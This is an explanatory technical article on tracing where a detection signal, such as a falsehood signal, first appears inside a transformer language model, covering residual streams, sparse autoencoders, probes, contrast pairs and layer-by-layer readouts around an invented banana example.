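# Tracing where a detection signal first appears in a language model

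## What a detection signal is and how a transformer builds it

A language model is a neural network that splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The network often represents information about the text that may never appear in its output, for example that a statement is false, a name is unknown, or a request is harmful. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reverse engineer such networks. One of its tasks is to find where in the network a signal of this kind begins, which parts produce it, and how it reaches the place where it affects the answer.

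Suppose a model is asked "The color of a banana is red?" and answers "No". (In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave nearly this prompt to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered "No" for red and "Yes" for yellow.) The answer comes out of the last layer at the last token, so the falsehood must have affected the model's computation somewhere before that. Where did it first have an effect?

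A *detection signal* is an internal quantity that differs reliably according to whether some condition holds. A falsehood signal, for example, is a number that is higher for false statements than for true ones, whether they concern bananas, tomatoes or snow. The vectors for "red" and "yellow" already differ at the input, but that difference only distinguishes the two words. It is the same in a sentence about bananas, where "red" is wrong, as in one about tomatoes, where "red" is correct. The *detection site* is the layer and token position at which a researcher measures the signal. One model can carry the same signal at many sites and at different strengths, so a claim that a model detects falsehood is incomplete without a site.

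### The residual stream

Language models of this kind are transformers. A transformer gives each token a starting vector, its embedding, and then runs the vectors through a stack of layers: 26 of them in Google's small Gemma 2 2B, 80 in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). Neither overwrites the vector at a token position. Each computes an output and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this accumulating vector the *residual stream*, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still adopts their description as its starting point. For token position $t$ and layer $\ell$,

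$$x_t^{\ell} = x_t^{\ell-1} + \sum_h o_t^{\ell,h} + m_t^{\ell}$$

where $x_t^{\ell}$ is the residual stream after the layer, $o_t^{\ell,h}$ is the output of attention head $h$, and $m_t^{\ell}$ is the output of the MLP. Following this back to the embedding $e_t$ gives a plain sum:

$$x_t^{\ell} = e_t + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\sum_h o_t^{k,h} + m_t^{k}\Big)$$

Everything in the stream at a given site therefore came from some *component*, meaning anything that adds to the stream: the embedding, a head, an MLP, or a smaller unit inside one. A component *reads* its input from the stream and *writes* its output to it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream's vector into one score (a logit) per vocabulary token, and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

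Because layers only add to the residual stream, a component in layer 30 can directly read what one in layer 3 wrote. According to Elhage and colleagues, information stays in the stream unless a later component removes it by writing its negative. They saw hints that some neurons and heads do this, so a signal can also fade with depth.

### What MLPs and attention heads can do

An MLP works on one token position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix:

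$$m_t = W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}}\, x_t)$$

(In most models, $x_t$ here already includes what the same layer's heads have added.) Each entry after $g$ is a neuron. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron as a pattern matched against the stream and a vector added in proportion to the match. An MLP can thus combine several facts present at one position, but it has no access to any other position.

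In the banana example, the stream at "red" initially holds nothing about bananas, so no MLP there can detect the falsehood until an attention head connects the two tokens. Heads in these models draw only on the current and earlier positions, and "red" comes after "banana", so the stream at "banana" can never register the falsehood. The architecture therefore makes "red" the earliest token at which the signal could exist.

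The output of a head at position $t$ is a weighted sum over the positions $s$ that it can draw on:

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, x_s, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The matrix $W_{OV}$ is the *OV circuit* (for "output" and "value"). It determines what the head copies from a token once it attends to it. The attention weights $A_{t,s}$, which add up to 1 over all $s$, come from the *QK circuit* (for "query" and "key"):

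$$S_{t,s} = \frac{x_t^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K, \qquad A_{t,s} = \frac{e^{S_{t,s}}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{S_{t,r}}}$$

Here $d_h$ is the head's internal width, often 64 or 128, far smaller than the stream's thousands of dimensions. The score $S_{t,s}$ measures how well the vector at the attending position (the query side) matches the vector at the attended position (the key side). The last formula, the softmax, turns scores into weights. The two circuits are separate, so if two later tokens attend to "banana" with equal weight through the same head, they receive exactly the same vector from it.

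An attention head can take part in detection in two ways. Its OV circuit can carry an existing signal from one token to another. The head can also compare the tokens itself. Its attention score depends on both tokens, so a match or mismatch between "red" and "banana" can set the attention weight.

### Directions, features and the models that find them

Researchers usually turn a vector of thousands of numbers into one signal by choosing a *target direction* $d$ and taking the dot product $d \cdot x_t^{\ell}$. A single coordinate of the stream would be a poor choice, because rotating every vector in the stream, and rotating the matrices that touch it to compensate, would give a model with identical behaviour. There is therefore no particular reason to expect any one coordinate to be meaningful. The dot product of $d$ with a sum of vectors is also the sum of the separate dot products, so a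 researcher can split the signal into each component's contribution.

Whether a given concept has a direction has to be tested empirically. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong claim, that networks represent all the features they use as linear directions, from a weak claim that they do so for some. Transformers arrange the days of the week in a circle, which counts against the strong claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the hypothesis a useful approximation, which seems about right. Truth is a borderline case. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that it occupies two dimensions, with one direction tied to whether the sentence is affirmative or negated, and *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) builds on their work. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured both directions layer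 by layer in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the direction that flips with negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general truth direction about 10%. By layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers the general direction became dominant. Truth may therefore occupy two dimensions only at one stage of the computation, and a single direction may work well at one depth and badly at another.

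Researchers need a way to find a target direction and to identify what else is present in the stream. Individual neurons are poorly suited to this because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is *superposition*, which means that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. The stream is even more crowded. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1. Researchers therefore look for *features*, units that are active on few inputs and often have a meaning that a person can state, such as "names of aunts and uncles".

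A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network that learns such features by rewriting an activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i z_i v_i, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The number $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. The row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ that produces it is the feature's encoder vector, and $v_i$, the direction the feature contributes, is its decoder vector. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activation, and the second penalty pushes most $z_i$ to zero. Some reconstruction error always remains, and any information in it has no label.

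An SAE describes the contents of the stream at one place, but not how an MLP turns the features before it into the features after it. A *transcoder* has the same form as an SAE, but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, inspected 50 random features of each kind from one layer of a 410-million-parameter model without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each feature reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, substituted one for all the MLPs of an 18-layer model, and the most likely next token stayed the same on half of their test prompts. They had left out the easy prompts, but the result still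 shows that the substitute is a different network. The subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise", raises doubt about how much transcoders add to the model's existing neurons. The same work lists released transcoders for Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3, which outsiders can use to check this.

### Why tracing is hard

If a transformer only added and multiplied by fixed matrices, tracing a signal would be bookkeeping. Three nonlinear operations spoil this.

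One is the MLP's function $g$. If a neuron outputs only the part of its input above 1.5, and two earlier components each supply 1, then either alone produces nothing, but together they produce 0.5. There is no obviously correct way to divide that 0.5 between them. Detection often involves this kind of combination, since neither "banana" nor "red" is false on its own, but the pair is.

Softmax also makes the attention weight on "banana" depend on the scores of all the other tokens, so a component can lower that weight by raising other scores, without changing the score for "banana".

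Before a head or an MLP reads the residual stream, the model normalizes the vector, typically by dividing it by a measure of its size. What a component adds to the stream therefore has less effect when the rest of the stream is large. Normalization can also be part of the mechanism under study. In a one-layer toy model, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) traces the effect of a truth direction on the model's confidence to the normalization step.

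The common workaround is to run the model once on a prompt, record the attention weights and normalization denominators, and hold them constant. Ameisen and colleagues do this and replace the MLPs with transcoder features. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, which they draw as an attribution graph. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph doesn't show why a head attended where it did, which may be the main thing to explain in the banana example.

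### Reading, writing and use

The question "Where does the model detect that the statement is false?" combines three questions: where an observer can read the signal, which components wrote it, and where the model begins to use it.

The least demanding test for a detection signal is whether a researcher can read it from the network's activations. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, gave Gemma 2 2B fifty questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and fifty about real ones. The length of the name's embedding separated the two with 83% accuracy before any layer had run. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) separated them perfectly from layer 5 on, and a single neuron at layer 15 reached 88%. The layer where a signal first appears therefore depends on how researchers measure it, and a signal found early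 may track something other than the condition of interest. Poulis and colleagues trained probes that separated true from false statements like "The city of Paris is in France" almost perfectly at layer 4. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 got nearly everything backwards, as they would if they were detecting whether the city and country belong together rather than whether the sentence is true.

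A probe can first succeed by picking up a faint early contribution, before later components supply most of the signal's eventual size. Other components may reduce the signal. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, for example, reports writes inside MLPs that oppose the truth direction. A head that writes the signal at the answer token may only be copying it from "red", where something else produced it.

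A later head or MLP responds to the signal only if its own input matrices read the direction $d$. If none do, the signal stays in the stream, where a probe can read it but the model doesn't use it. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied how Llama 3.3 70B represents the expertise of a conversation partner who never states it. Their probe did best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy against 25% by chance, and fell to near chance by layer 40. They then took pairs of dialogues that differed in one participant's expertise and added the difference in activations to one of the two runs, layer by layer. On a scale where 1 means that the change arrives in full at the last layer, the effect was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36. The 0.01 is more informative than the 0.86, because the effect must approach 1 as the injection nears the last layer. It also fits the finding that changes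 at layer 8 barely affected the most likely next words. The study covered one model and 28 synthetic dialogues, so the specific layer numbers may not generalize.

Some signals seem never to reach the answer. In one setting of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 74% of the trials where the model answered incorrectly. Galeone and colleagues found that adding their activation-derived direction for invented names made Gemma refuse less often and fabricate more.

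Activations can also affect a model's output when probes recover little from them. Huang and Chang, in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), studied image models that count objects. Swapping the activations of certain middle-layer tokens between runs changed the model's count, although probes recovered little about the count from those tokens. A search guided by probe accuracy alone would have missed these tokens.

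## Choosing the signal, the token position and the comparison

Tracing starts from a single number that the researcher wants to explain. In the banana example, this could be the model's preference for "No" over "Yes", the position of an activation along a falsehood direction, or the input to a feature labelled "false statement". These can lead back to different components, so the researcher should choose one before tracing. The choice of token and comparison prompt matters as much.

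### Four targets

The target closest to behaviour is a difference between two output logits:

$$s_{\text{logit}} = z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}} = (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}) \cdot \hat{x}_T^{L}$$

Here $\hat{x}_T^{L}$ is the normalized residual stream at the last token $T$ after the last layer $L$, and $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the rows of the output matrix for "Yes" and "No". The logit difference equals the log of the ratio of the two probabilities. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that promotes one-word answers in general, cancels out.

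A logit target is right for explaining why the model answered "No", but poor for explaining how the model registered a condition that may never affect the next word. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message. The model may continue with the harmless word "removed", and explaining that word doesn't directly explain how the model recognized the toxicity. They found that an internal target and a logit target lead to largely different circuits.

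The cheapest internal target is a difference of mean activations:

$$d = \frac{\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}}{\lVert \mu^{+} - \mu^{-} \rVert}, \qquad s = d \cdot x_t^{\ell}$$

where $\mu^{+}$ is the average activation at the detection site over inputs for which the condition holds, and $\mu^{-}$ the average over inputs for which it doesn't. A trained linear probe instead learns the direction that best separates the two groups. Poulis and colleagues used the logistic form

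$$p(\text{true} \mid x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (x - \bar{x})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

with $\bar{x}$ the mean of the training activations and $w$ the target direction.

The difference of means and the linear probe can give different directions even on perfect data. Suppose one coordinate of the stream holds the falsehood signal plus a number that depends on the topic, and a second coordinate holds the topic number alone. If the topics are balanced, the difference of means is $(1, 0)$. The best linear probe is $(1, -1)$, because subtracting the second coordinate removes the topic noise from the first. The probe classifies better, but tracing its direction back also leads to the components that write the topic number, which are unrelated to falsehood.

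A probe is therefore better for measuring how accurately the condition can be read from a site, and a difference of means is usually safer for finding what wrote the signal. Palit and colleagues traced the signal with the plain difference of means and measured accuracy with a probe, a version of that difference corrected for correlations between dimensions.

The fourth target is the input to a single SAE or transcoder feature, before its threshold:

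$$h_i = w_{\text{enc},i} \cdot x_t^{\ell} + b_i$$

A feature's input is a suitable target when the feature already responds to the condition and you want to know what activates it. Like the other targets, it can be split into parts. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on the combined output of a layer's attention heads and wrote each feature's input as a sum with one term per head.

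A feature's input is more useful than its activation because the activation is zero whenever the feature is off. If a "false statement" feature is off for "yellow", its input still shows how far below its threshold it was.

### Why the encoder is the target

According to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), a feature's encoder vector controls whether the feature activates, and its decoder vector matters only once it does. Finding what switched a feature on therefore means finding what raised $h_i$, and the formula for $h_i$ contains the encoder but not the decoder.

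The difference is largest for transcoders, whose features turn one kind of information into another. For example, a stream might have three coordinates: "red is here", "banana came earlier" and "this is false". A transcoder feature that detects the mismatch might have the encoder $(1, 1, 0)$ and the decoder $(0, 0, 1)$. An attention head that brings in the banana information adds $(0, 1, 0)$. This output has a dot product of 1 with the encoder, so the head gets credit for helping to activate the feature. Its dot product with the decoder is 0, so a researcher who used the decoder as the target would miss the head and credit only components that had already written "this is false" by some other route.

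The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues follow the same logic, with each edge running from the decoder of an earlier feature to the encoder of a later one. Kamath and colleagues instead use decoder vectors at both ends in graphs built from SAEs on the residual stream. They ignore the encoders because they regard an SAE's encoder as only a tool for inferring which features are active, whereas a transcoder's encoder is part of a network that stands in for the model's MLPs. Their graphs show how much of a feature's direction reached the stream, which differs slightly from what pushed the feature past its threshold.

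### Which token to read

Most studies of truth directions read the last token of the statement, often the full stop. Poulis and colleagues do so because attention gives that position access to everything before it, but the model may not have copied the signal there. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, list the assumption that it has among three flawed assumptions in the field. They divide "The city of Riga is in Latvia" into a part that can't yet be true or false ("The city of Riga is in") and the part that settles it ("Latvia"), and expect the signal to appear at the second.

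A researcher who reads only the last token can miss the signal or find it late. If no attention head copies the signal to that token, the researcher finds nothing and may conclude that the model detected nothing. If a head does copy it, the signal appears at the last token some layers after it formed, and tracing it back from there leads first to the head that copied it. For the banana prompt, it makes sense to start at "red", the earliest token at which the model can detect the falsehood.

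When a model writes a response, the informative tokens are often inside the response. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reports probes at every layer and at positions from the end of the question to the end of the response. The signal for whether the answer was correct was strongest at the words that state the answer, though it was also strong right after the prompt and rose again towards the end of the response. In an example from *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), where the question is about South Carolina's capital, that word is "Columbia". When the key words spanned several tokens, the last token worked better than the first, which makes sense because the model has read the whole answer only at that point.

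Comparisons across prompts should also match tokens by role, since the color word may be the sixth token in one prompt and the ninth in another. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) criticize existing methods for assuming that a circuit is the same at every position.

If the right position is unknown, a probe can help find it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad label whole statements and train a first classifier to score each token. They then mark as positive only the high-scoring tokens from the part that settles the statement, mark every other token as negative, and train the final probe on all of them. Across 16 models, this probe did about equally well on the last token and on all tokens together. Conventional last-token probes did much worse on all tokens, and produced confident classifications at words such as "the" and "city", where there was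 nothing to judge. The comparison puts the conventional probes at somewhat of a disadvantage because they were trained only on the last token, but it does show that a direction fitted at one token may mean little at another.

The wording around a statement can also change the direction a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on bare statements and on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts about cities, the two directions were almost perpendicular. The last token was a full stop in the first format and a colon in the second, so they reran the second with a full stop and got consistent results in the layers where truth directions emerge. It is therefore safest to fit the target direction in the same prompt format, and at the same kind of token, as the prompt under study.

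### Contrast pairs

A signal's value on one prompt means little, because much of it may come from the topic, format or position. A *contrast pair* holds these fixed. If "The color of a banana is red" and "The color of a banana is yellow" have the same number of tokens, the researcher can subtract one run from the other position by position. Everything before the color word is identical, so those activations cancel exactly. Unequal lengths break this alignment and add another difference between the prompts. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of length in their tasks, because the harder statements were also longer. A less common color such as "vermilion" may split into several tokens, so the tokenizer is worth checking.

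Even a well-matched pair differs in two respects, the truth of the statement and the word itself. A second pair, in which the same words have the opposite truth values, separates them:

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(\text{banana, red}) - s(\text{banana, yellow}) + s(\text{tomato, yellow}) - s(\text{tomato, red})\big]$$

If "red" adds a fixed amount to the signal wherever it occurs, the comparison adds that amount once and subtracts it once, so it cancels out. Any fixed effect of "banana" or "tomato" cancels out in the same way.

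Interventions should also run in both directions, changing a true statement's activations into a false statement's and the reverse, because adding a signal may be enough to change the answer even where removing it isn't. A rise in the falsehood signal also isn't simply a fall in the truth signal. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained separate "is true" and "is false" directions and found that the two effectively span 1.93 dimensions, where exact opposites would span 1 and perpendicular directions 2.

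The labels record what people believe rather than what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that learned nothing about Bissau has no basis for detecting that. One safeguard is to keep only the pairs that the model classifies correctly when prompted, but this discards cases in which the model represents the falsehood internally and still gives the wrong answer.

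### Cues that pass for detection

Matched pairs remove only the differences that their designer thought of. Palit and colleagues trained a probe on toxic sentences paired with polite rewrites of the same meaning, and concluded that it "strictly isolates the latent intent to harm". But most of the signal for individual prompts came from two features in the first layer, one that responds to insults about mental capacity and another that responds to strong expletives and slurs. The probe looks more like a detector of rude words than of intent, because the pairs hold the topic fixed but not the vocabulary.

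Their other concepts show similar problems. The most informative sentiment feature was present in 87 of 100 cases and responded almost identically to positive and negative film reviews, so it probably detected that the text was a review. A feature associated with multi-step reasoning appeared in 71 reasoning prompts and no simple recall prompts, but it responds to phrases of the form "formal or casual". A feature's label or its usefulness to a probe is therefore weak evidence that the feature detects the condition.

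A signal that seems to track falsehood may instead track surprise. "Banana" and "red" seldom go together, and a signal that tracks unlikely pairings would pass the banana and tomato test above, since "yellow" is also unusual for a tomato. Negation separates the two explanations, because "The color of a banana is not red" keeps the unlikely pairing but is true. The early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues got negated statements backwards, so they would have failed this control.

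Rare or unknown words are another possible explanation for a signal. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad included statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model has no evidence for or against. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these as true or false.

A general tendency to answer "Yes" can also look like detection. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a vector for some concept to a model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The version of Gemma 3 27B without post-training reported one in about 40% of these trials and in 42% of the trials with no injection. Whether a bias towards "Yes" explains the post-trained model's detections is a separate dispute. Trials with no injection give the false-positive rate, but they don't reveal a "Yes" bias that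 the injection itself causes. To test for that bias, researchers can make the same injection while asking unrelated questions whose answer is clearly "No". If "Yes" becomes more likely there too, the injection is pushing the model towards "Yes" directly.

A linear probe with fewer training examples than dimensions can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so only its score on unseen examples counts. Poulis and colleagues, for example, trained some probes on 1,116 statements in 4,096 dimensions. Retraining on shuffled labels and repeating the whole search, including the choice of the best layer and token, shows how high a score chance alone can produce. This test can't show whether a probe relies on a rare word instead of the concept, because shuffling breaks the link between the label and both of them.

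Held-out topics are better for that purpose. Poulis and colleagues scored probes by the chance that a random true statement ranks above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on one-step sums averaged 0.96 on statements about cities, which is hard to explain by shared vocabulary. A probe trained on counting how many of two cities lie in a country scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained directly on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was present but the first probe's direction didn't capture it. A probe can therefore fail on a new topic because its direction is too narrow, even when the model does detect the signal.

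### The banana example

The worked example used from here on is invented, including its numbers. A model reads an instruction to answer yes or no, followed by "The color of a banana is red" or "The color of a banana is yellow". The detection site is the color word, at whichever layer is being discussed. The target is a "this is false" direction $d$, which is the mean activation on false statements minus the mean activation on true statements in the same format. Those statements don't mention bananas or colors, so $d$ can't simply encode "red". The signal is the projection $d \cdot x$, where $x$ is the activation at the color word. The comparison is the signal for "red" minus the signal for "yellow".

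A few more prompts serve as controls:

| Prompt | Rival explanation | Signal expected if $d$ tracks falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| The color of a tomato is red | The word "red" | Low |
| The color of a tomato is yellow | The word "red" | High |
| The color of a banana is not red | An unusual pairing | Low |
| The color of a blicket is red | An unknown word | Low |
| Is it false that the color of a banana is red? | A tendency towards "No" | High, though the answer is "Yes" |

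## Reading the signal layer by layer

Once a researcher has chosen a direction, a token and a set of contrast pairs, they can read the signal after every layer. In the banana example, the signal for "red" minus the signal for "yellow" is 0 after each of the first four layers, 1.6 after layer 5, 3.4 after both layer 6 and layer 7, and 2.6 after layer 8.

Detection may begin at layer 5, which is the most obvious reading of this curve, but another readout could produce a different curve. Even on this curve, the starting layer depends on how the start is defined.

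### One direction for all layers

The numbers above use the same $d$ at every layer. Because layers only add to the stream, the change from one layer to the next is then exactly what the layer wrote along $d$:

$$d \cdot x_t^{\ell} - d \cdot x_t^{\ell-1} = d \cdot \Big(\sum_h o_t^{\ell,h} + m_t^{\ell}\Big)$$

So layer 6 wrote 1.8 more of the signal for "red" than for "yellow", and layer 8 wrote 0.8 less. The 0 for layer 7 is a net figure, so a head and the MLP in that layer could have written large amounts that cancelled out.

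A raw projection's main weakness is that it grows with the length of the activation vector. Activations tend to get longer with depth as layers add to them, so a signal can seem to strengthen even when its share of the activation hasn't changed. The size of a raw score is also a poor guide to how well it separates two groups. At the layers that Palit and colleagues singled out for toxicity, the average score on toxic prompts was 102.5 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.43 in Llama 3.2 1B, yet the probes there were about equally accurate (90.0% and 90.9%).

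One remedy is to divide by the vector's length. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026), in *SV-Detect*, do this in a detector of AI-written text, which scores each layer by the cosine between the activation and that layer's direction:

$$s_\ell = \frac{d_\ell \cdot x^{\ell}}{\lVert x^{\ell} \rVert}, \qquad \lVert d_\ell \rVert = 1$$

Suppose the stream has length 10 and its projection onto $d$ is 2. If the next layer doubles the whole vector, the projection rises to 4 but the cosine stays at 0.2. If the next layer instead doubles the length by adding a vector orthogonal to $d$, the projection stays at 2 and the cosine falls to 0.1, although nothing has removed the signal. The cosine is closer to what later components receive, because their input is normalized. A researcher can split the raw projection among components, so it makes sense to plot both. A third option is to divide the false-minus-true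 difference by the spread of the signal among statements with the same truth value, which measures how cleanly the two groups separate.

Normalization doesn't help if the direction changes between layers. Suppose layer 3 wrote the mismatch between "banana" and "red" along a different direction, and layer 5 read it and rewrote it along $d$. The curve would still show 0 until layer 5. This is a realistic concern for truth, because the balance between the two truth directions in Llama 3.1 8B shifted considerably between layers 7 and 12.

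To check whether information changes format between layers, researchers can train a probe at some layers and test it at others. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026), a study of Greek sentences, trained a single probe on layers 20 to 31 and applied it to each of layers 0 to 19. If a late probe fails at an early layer where a probe trained on that layer succeeds, the information is probably present there in another form. Activations need rescaling first, or the late probe may fail just because early vectors are shorter. The study also tested probes on tokens before the clause that determines the sentence type, and they stayed at chance at every layer. Researchers can run the same check on the banana prompt at "banana", where no layer can yet hold the falsehood.

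### A separate probe for each layer

Training a new probe at every layer, with its own direction $w_\ell$, removes the assumption of a fixed format. It also makes the scores harder to compare. A change in the score now has two parts:

$$w_\ell \cdot x^{\ell} - w_{\ell-1} \cdot x^{\ell-1} = w_\ell \cdot (x^{\ell} - x^{\ell-1}) + (w_\ell - w_{\ell-1}) \cdot x^{\ell-1}$$

The first term on the right is what the layer added, measured along the new direction. The second comes entirely from the change of direction, and it can be large even if the layer added nothing. Most studies with per-layer probes therefore compare the probes' accuracy on unseen examples instead of their scores.

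Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clear example in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. They hid a number in a text of about 16,000 tokens and asked a small 18-layer transformer for it at the end. The number was one of eight that differed only in the last digit. They trained a separate logistic regression for each layer to identify the number from the activations after that layer, at the last token of the question. Guessing would give 12.5% accuracy. Accuracy was 19.4% at layer 0 (the first layer), between 13.7% and 17.6% at layers 1 to 8, 47.7% at layer 9 and 95.3% at layer 10. It then fell gradually to 74.9% at the last layer.

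The gain from one layer to the next, $A_\ell - A_{\ell-1}$, gives a rough idea of where the information arrives. Qiao and colleagues also tested models in which every other layer could attend only to nearby tokens. In the version with a 128-token window, accuracy rose from 33% to 77% at layer 9, which had full attention, fell to 62% at layer 10, which had the window, and rose to 76% at layer 11, which had full attention again. The information evidently came in through the full-attention layers. An intervention supports this, since limiting those layers' attention to about 2,000 tokens badly hurt predictions that depended on distant text, while the same limit on the other layers had little effect.

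Drops in accuracy are harder to interpret. They show that the number can be decoded less easily with a linear probe at that token. The layer may have removed the information or added other information that interferes with the probe.

The type of probe matters too. On the plain transformer, a small neural network gave similar results to logistic regression, with 91.2% at layer 10. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) reached 30.6% at layer 0 and never exceeded 18.8% afterwards. A researcher who used only the random forest would have put the peak at layer 0 and missed the signal at layer 10 almost completely.

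### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe can also succeed by computing something the model hasn't computed. After layer 4, the stream at the color word might hold "banana" and "red" as separate pieces of information without holding "false". A linear probe can't correctly classify all four pairings of banana or tomato with red or yellow if its score is just a contribution from the fruit plus a contribution from the color. The two false pairings then have the same combined score as the two true ones, so the probe can't score both false ones high and both true ones low. A small neural network can easily learn the rule, so its success at layer 4 would show only that the fruit and color information was present.

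Even a linear probe can memorize words. If most training sentences with "red" are false, it can learn to label sentences with "red" as false. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), researchers introduced *control tasks*, which give each word type a random label, to measure how much a probe does this. "Red" might always get label A and "yellow" label B, whatever the sentence is about. A probe that does well on new sentences with such labels has learned to recognize words. Shuffling the labels example by example would instead leave no stable rule to learn.

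The gap between the real task and the control is the probe's *selectivity*:

$$\text{selectivity}_\ell = \text{performance}_\ell(\text{real labels}) - \text{performance}_\ell(\text{control labels})$$

*Where meaning lives* (2026) uses selectivity as its main measure at every layer, with permuted labels as the control. The control has to be run at each layer because words are easier to recognize at some depths than at others. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to name the current token and found that they did best in the earliest layers, worst around the middle, and somewhat better after that. A probe that relies on words will therefore tend to look strong in the early layers, which is where one would look for a signal's first appearance.

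Subtracting a baseline has its own problem, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, explain with parts of speech. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so the word alone predicts it well. Imagine a layer that holds only the exceptions, such as "run" used as a noun. A probe on that layer would do worse than a probe on the words, and the subtraction would give a negative number for a layer that holds something new. Their solution is to give the baseline $B$ to both probes:

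$$\text{gain} = \text{Perf}([B;\, x^{\ell}]) - \text{Perf}([B;\, 0])$$

One probe takes the baseline and the layer's activation as input, and the other takes the baseline and a vector of zeros. Comparing their performance measures only what the layer adds to the baseline, without penalizing the layer for lacking information the baseline already has.

Conditional probing can change the layer-by-layer curve. In ELMo, an older language model, plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits of usable information about coarse parts of speech in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the apparent decline. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, information about parts of speech that the input embedding lacked also lasted into deeper layers than subtraction suggested. Conditional probing made no difference for named entities and sentiment.

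Hewitt and colleagues used the embedding as the baseline. If $B = x^{\ell-1}$ instead, the same formula measures what layer $\ell$ adds to the layer before it. The result depends on which probes the researcher allows. An MLP computes its output from the vector already at that position, so a probe of unlimited power would gain nothing from it, and only attention could add information, by bringing it from other tokens. But a linear probe can gain from an MLP that turns "banana" plus "red" into "false". Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the general point with an encrypted document, which contains all the information in the original but is useless to a reader without the key.

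Conditional probing can also miss a strengthening signal. If the signal of 1.6 after layer 5 already separates every false statement from every true one, adding layer 6's output can't improve the probe's performance, even though layer 6 more than doubles the signal.

### Reading through the output layer

A different way to read an intermediate layer is to treat it as if it were the last. The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to the stream after layer $\ell$:

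$$z^{\ell} = W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(x_T^{\ell})$$

The result is a score for every vocabulary token at every layer. In the banana example, a researcher could follow the gap between the scores for "No" and "Yes" at the last token from layer to layer. The lens needs no training, so it can't learn the task. It assumes that intermediate layers already represent information in the format that the output matrix uses. Ordinary training doesn't directly encourage this, because it only scores the final output. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) describes an optional extra training loss that scores every layer's prediction, which would make the assumption safer.

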